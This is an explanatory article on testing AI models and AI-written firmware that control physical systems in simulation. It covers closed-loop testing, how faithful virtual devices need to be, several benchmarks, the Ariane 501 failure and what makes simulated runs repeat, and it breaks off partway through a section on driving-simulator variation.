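# Testing AI control of physical systems in simulation: replay, injected faults and virtual devices

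## What is tested when an AI controls a machine, and what replaces the machine?

In a cyber-physical system, such as a car, robot arm, lift or heating system, software reads sensors and drives actuators that change the physical world. Engineers commonly test this software against a simulator, a program that computes how the machine and its surroundings would respond. They usually do this because a simulator lets them try conditions that would be expensive, slow or unsafe to create with a physical prototype (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026, *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*). Engineers now use the same method to test both AI models that control machines and AI-written control software.

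General-purpose language models can now control robots, at least in simulation. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

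### The control loop

A sensor measures some property of the physical process, which engineers call the plant even when it is a room or a vehicle. The controller uses the measurement to compute the next command. An actuator, such as a motor, valve or heater, carries out the command and changes the plant, which affects the next measurement. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, similarly defines an industrial automation system as hardware and software that monitor and regulate a process through sensors, actuators and control logic, with minimal human input.

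In a small example, a language model keeps 100 kg of water warm with a 2 kW heater. It reads the temperature once a minute and switches the heater on below 58 °C and off above 62 °C. Water at 70 °C is dangerous. The thermometer is the sensor, the language model is the controller, the heater is the actuator and the water is the plant.

How fast the water warms follows from its heat capacity. Raising one kilogram of water by 1 °C takes about 4,186 joules, and a 2 kW heater delivers 2,000 joules a second. Ignoring heat loss, the rise in one minute is

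ΔT = (2,000 × 60) / (100 × 4,186) ≈ 0.29 °C.

At that rate, the water takes about 14 minutes to heat from 58 to 62 °C and, if the heater then stays on by mistake, another 28 minutes to reach 70 °C. With one reading a minute, the controller would have about 28 chances to correct the error before then. The water can also rise up to 0.29 °C above 62 °C before a reading shows it. A one-minute gap between readings is harmless here but would not be in a faster process.

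Between 58 and 62 °C the rule leaves the heater as it is, so a controller that must send "on" or "off" every minute needs to know the heater's present state as well as the temperature. A real tank also loses heat to the room, so the figure of 0.29 °C is an upper limit on how fast the water can warm. In a simulator without heat loss, the water would never cool, and the 58 °C threshold would have no effect after the first warm-up.

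### Three kinds of AI control

An AI model can act as a learned policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times during a movement. The common form in robotics is the vision-language-action model. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Google researchers made the first one, RT-2, in 2023. They further trained a language model that could process images on 130,000 robot demonstrations, until it could take a written instruction and a camera image and output numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. The largest version produced one to three commands a second. Valle and colleagues test a newer model of this type, GR00T N1.7, on a simulated robot arm. A single command in such a run means little by itself, so a test has to follow the whole movement and check where it ends.

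A language model can instead plan in words and call functions that the devices offer. In *SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated smart home, the model names a device, an operation and its parameters. The simulator updates the home's state if the operation is valid and otherwise rejects it, leaving the state unchanged. Xia's industrial version puts a digital twin, a software counterpart that stays synchronised with the equipment, between the language model and the machines. The twin gives the model the equipment's current state and a set of functions to call, and other software translates those calls into machine operations.

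The water-tank controller uses this kind of function calling, with one function to read the temperature and one to switch the heater. A validity check doesn't test whether a command suits the current temperature, so it would accept "heater on" at 69 °C.

In the remaining arrangement, the language model writes the machine's firmware, the program stored on its chip, beforehand. No AI model takes part once the machine is running, so the test covers a fixed program. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had eight language models write firmware for 598 tasks. Their only error reports came from a compiler, the program that translates source code for the chip. The code compiled in 99.7% of cases, but 19.9% of the compiled firmware failed when run on virtual circuit boards. On the worst combination of chip and software framework, 73% failed.

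The boundaries between these arrangements are changing. Williams notes that in 2022 a language model in Google's SayCan system could break "clean up the spill" into steps, but other software had to produce every movement. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can specify gripper positions itself, though it pauses for seconds at a time between movements.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much the connection between model and machine matters. It tested the same language models on simulated robots with several kinds of connection. The models sent motor commands directly, wrote a controller in Python, steered a policy that others had trained, or trained their own. A model's score depended as much on the robot and the connection as on the model. A test result therefore applies to a model with a particular connection, and safe performance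 when steering a walking policy is little evidence of how the model would behave if it controlled the motors directly.

Berman and colleagues also had to pause the simulator between calls to the language model. Controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and a model answering without extended reasoning gave one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The test therefore measured the choice of commands, but not whether they would have arrived in time. They present this as a way to find the upper limit of a model's ability, which is fair, but it is not evidence that the robot would stay on its feet. Delay matters much less for the water tank, where a reading comes once a minute and a controller that takes five seconds to answer loses almost nothing.

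In those trials, published in July 2026, no model got the simulated G1 to stand up from a collapsed position. By November, every model in the Artificial Analysis test walked a simulated G1 to its goal in every navigation episode. The tasks and set-up were different, so the difference between the results isn't a clean measure of progress. Artificial Analysis gave each model five practice episodes per task and let it keep the notes and code it had written, then scored it on ten new scenes. Even with that practice, results varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra got perfect scores on the toy piano, the abacus and a conveyor-belt assembly task. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no run finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

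### Open loop and closed loop

Simulated tests differ in whether the virtual environment responds to the controller. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles, calls testing closed-loop when the environment takes the actions of the tested element into account. For example, simulated cars might brake because the automated car has changed lanes. In open-loop testing, the environment stays the same whatever the tested element does, and the regulation gives the example of a system that runs against a recorded traffic situation.

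For the tank, an open-loop test would feed the language model a recorded series of temperatures and check each command against the rule. This test is easy to run, and it does find wrong commands. But if the model fails to switch the heater off at 62.2 °C, the recorded temperatures still fall, because the heater did go off in the original run, and the model's next reading looks normal. In a closed-loop test, the simulated water would be at about 62.5 °C a minute later and, if the heater stayed on, at 70 °C within half an hour. Only the closed-loop test can show whether the model notices its mistake and recovers.

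Inputs that never change can hide a fault. Zhao and colleagues describe firmware for a light sensor that was supposed to alternate between measuring ultraviolet and ambient light. The coding agent, a language model that writes and runs code, had set the wrong control bit, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode and the ultraviolet reading stayed at zero. A working sensor would also report zero indoors, so the log looked right. Once the agent could control the virtual sensor, it set the ultraviolet level to 1,500, saw that the log still showed zero, and found and fixed the error. Across the tasks in the study, letting agents read the log of a run with static inputs raised the share they passed by only 0.9 percentage points, because misleading logs led them to break nearly as many working programs as they repaired. Letting them change the inputs and inspect the components raised the share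 from about 80% to 89.1%.

Changing an input by hand does not close the control loop, because the virtual sunlight does not depend on what the firmware does. García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) close the loop in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*. They run firmware written by language models on an emulated ESP32, a small microcontroller, and connect it over a serial link to a program that simulates the process. The firmware's commands change the simulated process, which determines the next sensor readings. Their five tasks start with filling and draining a tank and go on to a thermal chamber, both of which closely resemble the heated water.

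Their argument for going to this trouble is that control code can look reasonable to a reviewer and still fail once sensor readings arrive at awkward moments, or once it has to wait, time out and resume a sequence. Their hidden tests accordingly include stale sensor readings, time limits and interlocks, the rules that forbid one action while another is under way. Over 420 runs with seven models, the best of them, GPT-5.4, still did not pass everything. (Both this benchmark and *EmbedGym* also use "closed loop" for the coding agent's own cycle of writing, running and repairing a program. That is a separate loop from the one between sensor and actuator, and a test can have either without the other.)

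### From model-in-the-loop to the test track

Closed-loop tests differ in how much of the real machine they include. Engineers usually begin with everything simulated, then replace simulated parts with real ones step by step. Valle and colleagues describe the stages up to real control hardware, and the EU regulation adds a stage with a real vehicle. A 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, did not change the regulation's definitions of these stages.

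| Stage | Real | Simulated | For the water tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | The control method, as mathematics or early code | The plant, sensors and actuators; no final control software or hardware yet | The 58/62 °C rule, run against the heating equation |
| Software-in-the-loop | The control software, or something very close to it | The control hardware, sensors, actuators and plant | The language model with its instructions and functions, run against a simulated thermometer, heater and water |
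| Hardware-in-the-loop | The final control software on the final control hardware | The plant, and the sensors and actuators around the hardware | The control unit, wired to a computer that calculates the water temperature |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole vehicle, on a test bed or track | Surrounding traffic and other parts of the scene | Nearest equivalent: the real tank and heater, with simulated demand for hot water |

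The model-in-the-loop stage catches errors in the control rule itself, such as thresholds so close together that the heater would switch on and off constantly. Simulating the tank at this stage takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The stage does not test whether a language model will follow the rule.

Software-in-the-loop testing addresses that question, and Valle and colleagues place their own study in this category. When a language model controls the heater, the control software includes the model, the written instructions it receives, the functions it can call and the code that turns its replies into commands. All of these affect what the heater does, so replacing any of them after the test puts an untested controller into service.

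Emulated chips fall between the software and hardware stages. In *EmbedGym*, the firmware is the same file an engineer would load onto a physical board, but a program emulates the processor that runs it. A run can therefore expose a wrong register setting or an inverted pin without a physical board, provided the virtual devices around the chip behave like real ones.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing uses the real electronics, including their timing and wiring faults. Engineers still don't need a finished machine, because the simulator generates the signals that the missing sensors and mechanical parts would send. If the AI model runs in a distant data centre, the test should also include the network link, since a lost connection can leave a heater on just as a bad decision can.

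In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real vehicle moves but the hazards around it are still simulated. The tyres, brakes and steering respond as they do on the road, while a car cutting in exists only as signals to the sensors. The next stage is the proving ground, a track closed to traffic where engineers can put physical dummies in the vehicle's way. The regulation also defines driver-in-the-loop testing, in which a person sits in a driving simulator so that engineers can study how people and the automation work together.

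Using a real part removes the need to assume how that part behaves, but it restricts how the test can be run. A simulated tank can pause while the language model composes its answer, then skip to the next reading. If each answer takes three seconds, a simulated day of 1,440 readings takes 72 minutes. With the real tank, the same test takes a full day, and testing a heater that is stuck on produces 100 kg of dangerously hot water.

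## How closely must a virtual device match the real one?

A virtual device is software that replaces a sensor, an actuator or a circuit board and responds to the controller as the real one would. A faithful copy takes far more work to build than a crude one, and it can run more slowly than the hardware it replaces. The extra work is worthwhile only if it exposes mistakes that a crude copy would miss.

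### Five levels of virtual device

The simplest virtual device is a stub, which gives the same reply to every request. For the water tank, which a language model keeps between 58 and 62 °C, a stub heater might answer "on" to every command. This is enough to test whether the model calls the right function with valid parameters and can read the reply. It can't expose a controller that never checks whether the water warms, because that controller switches the heater on, reads "on" and passes every run. A better controller would check the thermometer ten minutes later and raise an alarm if the water was no warmer. If the thermometer were also a stub, fixed at 57 °C, the better controller would raise that alarm in every run and score worse than the one that never checks.

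A state machine stores its current state and changes it by fixed rules when a command arrives. A heater simulated this way starts off, and once the controller switches it on, it stays on until switched off. This can expose a controller that loses track of where it is in the process. If the controller sends "off" at 60 °C while the water is still warming to 62 °C, the log records the heater switching off too early. The water temperature still doesn't respond, because nothing links the heater's state to the thermometer.

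A virtual device at the next level follows a real communication protocol and uses the same names, units and error messages as the physical product. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated home built on Matter, the industry standard for how smart-home devices communicate. It reports room temperatures in hundredths of a degree. In that unit, water at 58 °C would read 5800, and a controller that compared 5800 with 62 would treat the water as far too hot and never heat it. A tester whose own state machine used whole degrees would miss this mistake.

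An emulated chip goes further and runs the device's actual firmware, instruction by instruction. It can expose errors inside the program, such as a wrong control bit, a number too large for the space reserved for it, or a timer that never expires. By itself, it doesn't simulate the water, so someone still has to supply the temperatures.

At the last level, the device is coupled to a model of the plant. Suppose the tank loses 140 watts to the room. With the heater working, the water gains

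(2,000 − 140) × 60 / (100 × 4,186) ≈ 0.27 °C a minute.

If the heater has burnt out but still reports "on", the water loses about 0.02 °C a minute. After ten minutes it is 0.2 °C cooler, whereas a working heater would have made it 2.7 °C warmer. Unlike the stub, this test distinguishes a controller that reads the thermometer, and so has clear evidence of the fault, from one that relies on the heater's report and lets the tank go cold.

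Few test systems include every level. SimuHome has a real protocol and a plant model but no emulated chip. Others emulate the chip but simplify the protocol, or copy the protocol but leave out the physics.

### SimuHome: a real protocol with simple physics

Seo and colleagues modelled 17 types of device, from dimmable lights to dishwashers, using the commands and settings that Matter defines. They also enforced the order of commands where it matters. For example, an air conditioner must be on before the controller can change its fan speed. They left out the parts of Matter that secure messages and add new devices to the home network, so a run can't test how a controller handles a device that fails to join.

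Each room has a temperature, a humidity, a light level and a dust level. Except for light, which the simulator recalculates from scratch, these values change gradually. Every tenth of a simulated second, the program adds the effects of all running devices and then moves the value slightly back towards the room's resting level:

new value = x + α × 0.1 × (b − x),

where x is the value after the devices have acted, b is the resting level and α sets how fast the room returns to it. The default α is 0.0002 for temperature, 0.01 for humidity and 0.1 for dust. Dividing 1 by α gives the number of seconds in which the room covers about 63% of the way back: some 83 minutes for temperature, 100 seconds for humidity and 10 seconds for dust.

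Ten seconds is implausibly fast for dust to return to a real room. Seo and colleagues state that they designed the equations for evaluating language models, not for accurate physics. The equations are good enough to test whether a model switches on the air purifier when someone complains of itchy eyes, but not to decide how long the purifier should run.

The simulator can also skip ahead. If a user wants the dryer to start 11 minutes after the dishwasher finishes, the program jumps to that moment and checks whether the dryer is running. The benchmark has 600 episodes covering six types of request. Each type has 50 feasible requests and 50 that the model should decline, for example because the device doesn't exist or the stated times contradict each other. Seo and colleagues tested 16 language models and retrained versions of two of them, for a total of 18 agents. The three strongest performed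 as follows on the feasible requests.

| Request | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a reading or setting | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Carry out an explicit command | 84% | 76% | 86% |
| Act on an indirect complaint ("it feels sticky") | 44% | 60% | 80% |
| Act at a stated time | 50% | 44% | 60% |
| Act when an appliance finishes | 46% | 60% | 72% |
| Coordinate the timing of several appliances | 34% | 46% | 56% |

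Scheduling requests failed most often. GPT-5.1 scored 30 percentage points lower on coordinating appliances than on explicit commands, and GPT-4.1 scored 50 points lower. GPT-4.1 declined only 12% of the requests with contradictory clock times, and in 40 of its 44 failures it did not detect the contradiction. GPT-5.1 declined all of these requests, but it often took more than 100 seconds to process a scheduling request.

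These models date from 2025, but newer ones show a similar weakness in *SMH-Bench*, where the best score for scheduling was 70.7%, compared with 95.3% for simple commands. The benchmark is large, with 1,100 tasks and homes of up to 135 devices. Its device states change when a command arrives, not through heat or moisture building up over time. This makes it better than SimuHome for testing whether a model can find the right device in a crowded home, but worse for testing whether the model can follow a process.

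Scheduling is difficult partly because of how the virtual devices reply. When a model sends a wrong command directly, SimuHome returns an error. In an analysis of four models, over 40% of the successes with explicit commands came after such a correction. When a model schedules a command for later, the simulator only confirms that it has stored the command, and the model gets no error message if the command then fails. Seo and colleagues chose this design because real smart-home platforms can't check a future command either, since the home may have changed by then.

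GPT-4.1 failed 85 feasible scheduling episodes. When prompted to review its schedule and inspect the home afterwards, it repaired 7 of them. When a simulated user told it that the device was not in the expected state, it repaired 52. A virtual device that reported this itself would have produced much better scores, but they would have been misleading about a real home.

Added realism can also cause false failures. Matter lights can fade to a new brightness, and GPT-4.1 often chose a fade of two or three seconds. The benchmark checked the brightness immediately, while the light was still fading, and recorded a failure. When the benchmark waited three seconds before checking, GPT-4.1's score on indirect complaints rose from 44% to 62%. The early check would not have caused these failures if the virtual light had changed instantly. When a virtual device takes time to act, the test oracle (the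 rule that decides whether a run passed) has to allow for that time.

### The ESP32 benchmark: real firmware and a plain serial link

García-Carrasco and colleagues' benchmark runs AI-written firmware on an ESP32 chip emulated in the open-source program QEMU. It emulates the chip but reduces communication with the simulated plant to short lines of text, sent over the chip's serial port (UART). The plant sends a reading such as "SENSE TEMP 47", and the firmware replies with a command such as "ACT HEATER OFF". A fault frame such as "FAULT SENSOR_TIMEOUT" signals that a sensor has stopped reporting. The test accepts only the exact wording of each command, so firmware that chooses the right action but misspells the command fails.

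Unlike the water tank, the thermal chamber responds to its control input with a delay. The firmware must turn the heater on below 47 °C and off above 52 °C. Because of the delay, it must also turn the heater off early if the temperature is between 50 and 52 °C and rising. The chamber must never exceed 56 °C. A list of fixed inputs can check the two thresholds, but the test needs a plant model that includes the delay to show the overshoot.

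The models have no access to the tests that decide whether they pass. The first stage builds the code on an ordinary computer and checks, for example, whether the pump stays on while the tank level is between its thresholds. The second stage runs the firmware in QEMU against the plant. Seven models attempted five tasks three times under each of four feedback conditions, for 420 runs in total. Each cell below gives the number of passes out of 15.

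| Model | One attempt, no testing tools | Tests its own work, then submits once | Resubmits, told only pass or fail | Resubmits, told what failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
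| All models, out of 105 | 37 | 39 | 48 | 56 |

The simulator helped models little when they had to decide for themselves what to test. Letting them build, run and check their own code raised the total only from 37 to 39, while a description of the failure raised it to 56. García-Carrasco and colleagues explain that a model can mislead itself by testing the low and high thresholds, seeing both work, and never trying the band between them or the exact moment of a timeout. Differences between single cells need caution because, with 15 runs in each, two pass rates usually have to differ by about 45 percentage points for the experiment to detect the difference reliably.

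Some programs passed the first stage and failed only when the plant responded to them, so they would have counted as correct without the second stage. The mixing tank caused the most failures of this kind. Its firmware must control a water inlet and a heater together, keep the heater off when the water level is low, and keep the temperature under 51 °C. When GPT-5.4-mini tested its own work, it consistently passed the first stage on this task and then failed in closed loop. In the same condition, GPT-5.4 failed only once, also in closed loop, on a filter tank. The firmware for that task has to wait for three clear water samples, let the tank settle for at least 400 milliseconds, and start again if something disturbs the water.

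The serial link also delivers the thermometer's reading as a line of text, whereas a thermometer on a physical board usually delivers a voltage or a coded signal that the firmware must convert. The wrong control bit that kept the *EmbedGym* light sensor out of ultraviolet mode could not occur in this benchmark, because a line of text has no control bits. García-Carrasco and colleagues list other effects that appear fully only on real hardware, including irregular sensor timing, communication delays and start-up behaviour.

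### EnvTrace: exact commands without the physics

A synchrotron is a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays, and a beamline is a station where scientists direct those X-rays at a sample. A bad motor command can waste scarce beamline time or damage expensive equipment. In *EnvTrace*, van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues (2025) tested language models that turn a scientist's request into Python code for a beamline at Brookhaven National Laboratory.

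The simulator exposes the same named control variables as the real beamline and stores the position of each motor, so code runs on both without changes. It doesn't generate detector images or calculate how a sample heats up. Commands to equipment that doesn't matter for the test go to a stub, a program that ignores them.

As the code runs, the simulator records every change of a variable, with its new value and time. EnvTrace then lines this record up with one from reference code. For tasks without heating, the score is

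0.8 × (share of changes that match) + 0.2 × (timing score).

In tasks with heating, matching changes count for 0.6 of the score, and timing and the temperature curve count for 0.2 each. The wording of the code doesn't affect the score, so a model can use other variable names or a different kind of loop.

One task required measurements on a grid from 0 to 0.3 mm across and from 0 to 0.6 mm up. The language model Athene-v2 wrote a loop that looks almost the same as the reference, but it used the command "move by this much" instead of "move to this position". The moves therefore add up, and the sample ends 1.8 mm across and 3.6 mm up. A stub motor that returns "done" would accept all of those commands, but a state machine that adds up the moves exposes the error without simulating any physics.

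Scoring is harder when there are several good ways to do a job. GPT-5 measured the same grid in a zigzag, which shortens the motors' path and works as long as the sample starts at the corner. Only 60% of its changes matched the reference, so its score was 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.871 ≈ 0.65. Athene-v2's faulty scan got 0.53. Scores this close do little to distinguish a sound scan from a useless one. Van der Vleuten and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch can be a valid alternative, and suggest that a fuller simulator could compare the X-ray data instead. The added physics would be useful here because the test could score the measurements regardless of the route.

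Every closed model in the study passed a strict version of the comparison more than 90% of the time across 116 simple tasks. On 20 tasks with loops and conditions, the best of the 31 models, Grok-4 Fast, passed 60%. Two beamline scientists passed 55% and 40%, even after their code was corrected in the simulator. The scientists scored low mostly because the references left out many acceptable answers.

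### Ten bugs in a drone

These three benchmarks use different tasks, so they can't show what happens to a given bug as the level of detail changes. In *Testing Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio (2023) tested the same bugs in several set-ups using the Crazyflie, a small quadcopter with open-source hardware and software. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that tests improve with each step towards the real machine.

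They put ten bugs into the drone's firmware, one at a time. They ran each version on an emulated chip with simulated physics, on the drone's real chip with the same simulated physics, and in actual flight. Including one bug-free run in each set-up, there were 33 tests. They also built a fully mathematical version, which replaces the firmware with equations, but left it out of the comparison because only four of the ten bugs could exist in it.

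The replication report that Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio (2025) published under the same title summarises which bugs each set-up could reveal. All three tested the control function itself equally well. The real chip showed timing more accurately, but the emulated chip could exercise more of the low-level code.

This last result comes from how the simulated readings get into the firmware. A real chip on a desk isn't in a moving drone, so the engineers fed in the readings through a debugger, which can stop the chip and write to its memory. Values that enter this way can bypass the code that normally reads the sensors. In the emulator, virtual sensors can take the place of the real ones, so that code runs, and tests there may reveal bugs in it that tests on the real chip miss.

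The simulated set-ups also missed some bugs and showed problems that did not occur in flight. Mandrioli and colleagues conclude that the set-ups do not form a hierarchy, and recommend making them as different from one another as possible instead of making each as realistic as possible.

Removing a real part can even help find a bug. In a separate example with a simulated motor, Mandrioli and colleagues first introduced an error in one calculation, then ran the correct program every 0.06 seconds instead of every 0.05. Both faults made the motor swing back and forth after each change of target, and the recordings looked alike. Testers can tell such faults apart by running the software without the hardware. The swinging stops if the hardware was at fault and continues if the software was.

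They also found that control software tolerates many bugs, because feedback corrects their effects. Suppose a bug makes the tank's heater deliver 1.5 kW instead of 2 kW. Warming the water from 58 to 62 °C then takes about 21 minutes instead of 15, but the temperature still stays in its band. A test that checks only the temperature will pass, however good its virtual devices are. To find this bug, the test must also check the heating time.

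The evidence comes from one drone and ten bugs, with each bug tested once in each set-up. That is too little to tell how often an emulator gives a better test than real hardware, but enough to show that more real parts don't always make a better test. Tests also took longer on the emulated chip, up to 12 hours compared with less than a couple of hours on the real one.

### Ariane 501: the part that engineers simulated

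On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up 39 seconds after the start of its main engine ignition sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket carried two, with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over if the other failed.

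The software in Ariane 5's inertial reference units came largely from Ariane 4. It included a routine for aligning the unit on the launch pad, which kept running for about 40 seconds of flight although it served no purpose after lift-off. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, and the number became too large. The active unit's computer then shut down, as its specification required for any such error. The backup had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer received diagnostic data from the failed active unit, processed it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

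Before the flight, engineers had run a large number of closed-loop simulations of the whole mission, with much of the real equipment connected. The two inertial units were missing, and purpose-built software supplied their output. The original plan had been to connect the real units and feed them artificial sensor signals. In 1992 the project dropped that plan, for four reasons:

- The units counted as fully tested on their own.
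- The test electronics couldn't produce signals precise enough for the navigation software.
- Engineers could simulate a failing unit only with a model.
- The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6.

The Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the decision carried a definite risk. The simulated units sent the readings that healthy units should send, but they did not contain the alignment routine, so the overflow could not occur in them. More precise output would not have exposed it. The Board thought the engineers should have accepted less precision to have the real units in the loop.

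The manufacturer tested the real units thoroughly on their own, but never with Ariane 5's flight path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the specification. The full simulations used the right flight path but left out the units' software, so no test ran the software on that path. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the software on a computer with the recorded trajectory, without needing a rocket or the physical unit.

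### Choosing the match by the fault

How closely a virtual device must match the real one depends on the fault the test is meant to find. An engineer can trace the chain of events from the fault's cause to the point where the test would detect it. Every part involved in that chain must be real or properly modelled, and must receive the values it will receive in use. Everything else can be a stub. For Ariane 501, the chain ran from the rocket's trajectory through the alignment routine to the shutdown of the unit, and the simulated units broke it in the middle. For the water tank, the required match differs from fault to fault.

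| Fault to find | What the test has to include | What can stay crude |
|---|---|---|
| The model calls a function that doesn't exist | The list of functions and their replies | The heater and the water |
| The model loses track of whether the heater is on | The heater's stored state | The physics of the water |
| The controller reads 5800 as whole degrees | The real units and message format | The physics of the water |
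| The firmware keeps heating after the thermometer goes silent | The real firmware, its timers and the link to the thermometer | The exact heat loss |
| The controller never notices a burnt-out heater | A heater that can report "on" without heating, and water that responds | The chip inside the heater |
| Water at the top of the tank gets dangerously hot while the thermometer at the bottom reads 60 °C | A model with different temperatures at different heights, or a real tank | The communication protocol |

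The tank equation used so far assumes one temperature throughout the tank, so it would fail the last row even though it belongs to the most detailed of the five levels.

The rule works only for faults someone has thought of. Ariane's engineers looked for conversions that might overflow and protected four of the seven variables at risk. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, whose value they believed could not grow too large. The best argument for the Board's recommendation to run closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as technically feasible is that a real part can have faults that nobody knew to include in a model. The drone study shows that a test can still bypass some of a real part's code. It therefore makes sense to choose most virtual devices for particular faults, and to run at least one further test with the real software and realistic inputs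 to look for faults that nobody has listed.

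## What makes a simulated run repeat exactly?

When a test fails, an engineer usually wants to run it again to find the cause, and once more after the repair. If the runs don't match, a pass after the repair could mean that the repair worked or that the failure only happens sometimes. Software engineers call a test flaky when it passes on some runs and fails on others with nothing changed.

### What a deterministic run requires

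A run is deterministic if the same starting state, inputs and seed always give the same output. At each step, the simulator computes

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ, rₜ),

where sₜ is the complete state of the simulation at step t, uₜ is the input and rₜ is a random draw, such as noise on the thermometer. A program computes the whole series of draws from one starting number, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same series. If two runs start in the same state and get the same inputs and draws, they reach the same state after one step, and therefore after two, and so on to the end.

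In a closed loop, the input includes the controller's command, so the controller has to be repeatable too. The function f also has to be the same in both runs. This is hard because f covers everything the computer does between one step and the next. For the water tank, an engineer would have to keep all of the following the same.

| What to fix | What can differ otherwise |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The second test begins with water still warm from the first |
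| Time step | With 60-second steps, the water passes 62 °C after 840 seconds; with 45-second steps, after 855 |
| Seeds | Someone runs a bath at 7:00 in one run and at 7:10 in the next |
| Order of events and threads | A reading and a heater command fall at the same moment, and either can come first |
| Software versions | An update changes how the simulator calculates heat loss |
| Hardware | Another processor adds the same numbers in a different order |
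| The AI model's output | At 62.1 °C, the model switches the heater off in one run and asks for another reading in the next |

Seeds are the easiest of these to fix, but they only control variation that comes from random draws. Valle and colleagues tested three systems whose runs vary for different reasons. One assigns lifts to passengers with a genetic algorithm, which searches for good solutions partly by random trial. Another, the robot-arm model GR00T, turns random noise into movements. A seed can fix the random draws in both. The third, a small wheeled robot, varies mainly because its simulator, image processing and internal messages take slightly different amounts of time on each run, and a seed can't control those timing differences.

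### How rounding can separate two runs

Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. The usual format, double precision, keeps about 16 significant digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Suppose a simulated tank has three heaters, which warm the water by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 °C in one minute. A safety cut-out switches them all off if the total is greater than 0.6 °C, and they stay off until someone resets it. If the program adds 0.1 and 0.2 first, rounding in double-precision arithmetic makes the total slightly more than 0.6 and the cut-out trips. It doesn't trip if the program adds 0.2 and 0.3 first. The difference between the totals is too small for any thermometer to measure, but the tank then goes cold in one run and stays hot in the other.

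This tiny difference matters because of the threshold. Without the cut-out, the two temperatures would stay practically equal all day. Driving has many such thresholds, for example between pulling into a gap and waiting for the next one.

Rounding makes a run unrepeatable only if something else changes the order of the additions. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that a program that does the same additions in the same order on the same hardware makes the same rounding error every time.

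### Where the variation comes from

A run may not repeat exactly if some parts of the simulator follow the computer's clock instead of simulated time. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) gives the example of a slow computer that needs 10 seconds to simulate one second, and a fast one that needs 2. If a program waits 5 real seconds before it sends a command, the command arrives after 0.5 simulated seconds on the slow computer and after 2.5 on the fast one. A language model that takes 3 seconds to answer in one run and 5 in the next causes the same problem, unless the simulator pauses until the answer arrives.

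Thread scheduling can make two runs of the same simulation differ. Large simulators divide their work into threads, which can run at the same time on different processor cores. The operating system decides which thread runs when, depending on what else the computer is doing. If the thread that moves the traffic finishes before the one that reads the sensors, the controller receives the new positions; otherwise it receives the old ones. Many simulators therefore offer a synchronous mode, which completes the tasks of each time step in a fixed order. A stricter remedy is to run everything on one core, but this loses the speed of parallel work.

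A simulator's **physics engine** calculates how objects move and collide. Game engines often set its next time step to the time the last picture took to draw, so that the game keeps up with real time on any computer. On a busy computer the steps get longer and objects can move differently, so a repeatable test needs a fixed time step.

**Rendering** draws the images that virtual cameras record. If the engine draws an image between two physics updates, it may have to estimate where the objects are. Surface textures can also load at different speeds. Both can affect a camera-based controller even when every car is in exactly the same place.

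**Parallel arithmetic.** Graphics processors (GPUs) speed up a long sum by splitting it among many cores. If each core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition varies from run to run, and so does the rounding. Programmers can avoid this by fixing the order.

Chance and colleagues add less obvious causes of differences between runs. A route-finding program may choose at random between two equally good paths. Radiation or faulty hardware can flip a single bit in memory, which is more likely in tests that run for thousands of hours. Error-correcting memory repairs such flips.

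### How far simulated cars stray

In 2021, Chance and colleagues measured the variation in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. They simulated a T-junction where cars and pedestrians followed fixed routes, with no AI driver. They ran each of six scenarios 1,000 times in synchronous mode, with a fixed time step of 0.05 seconds. They also ran other programs to load the computer to various levels, up to about 95% of capacity.

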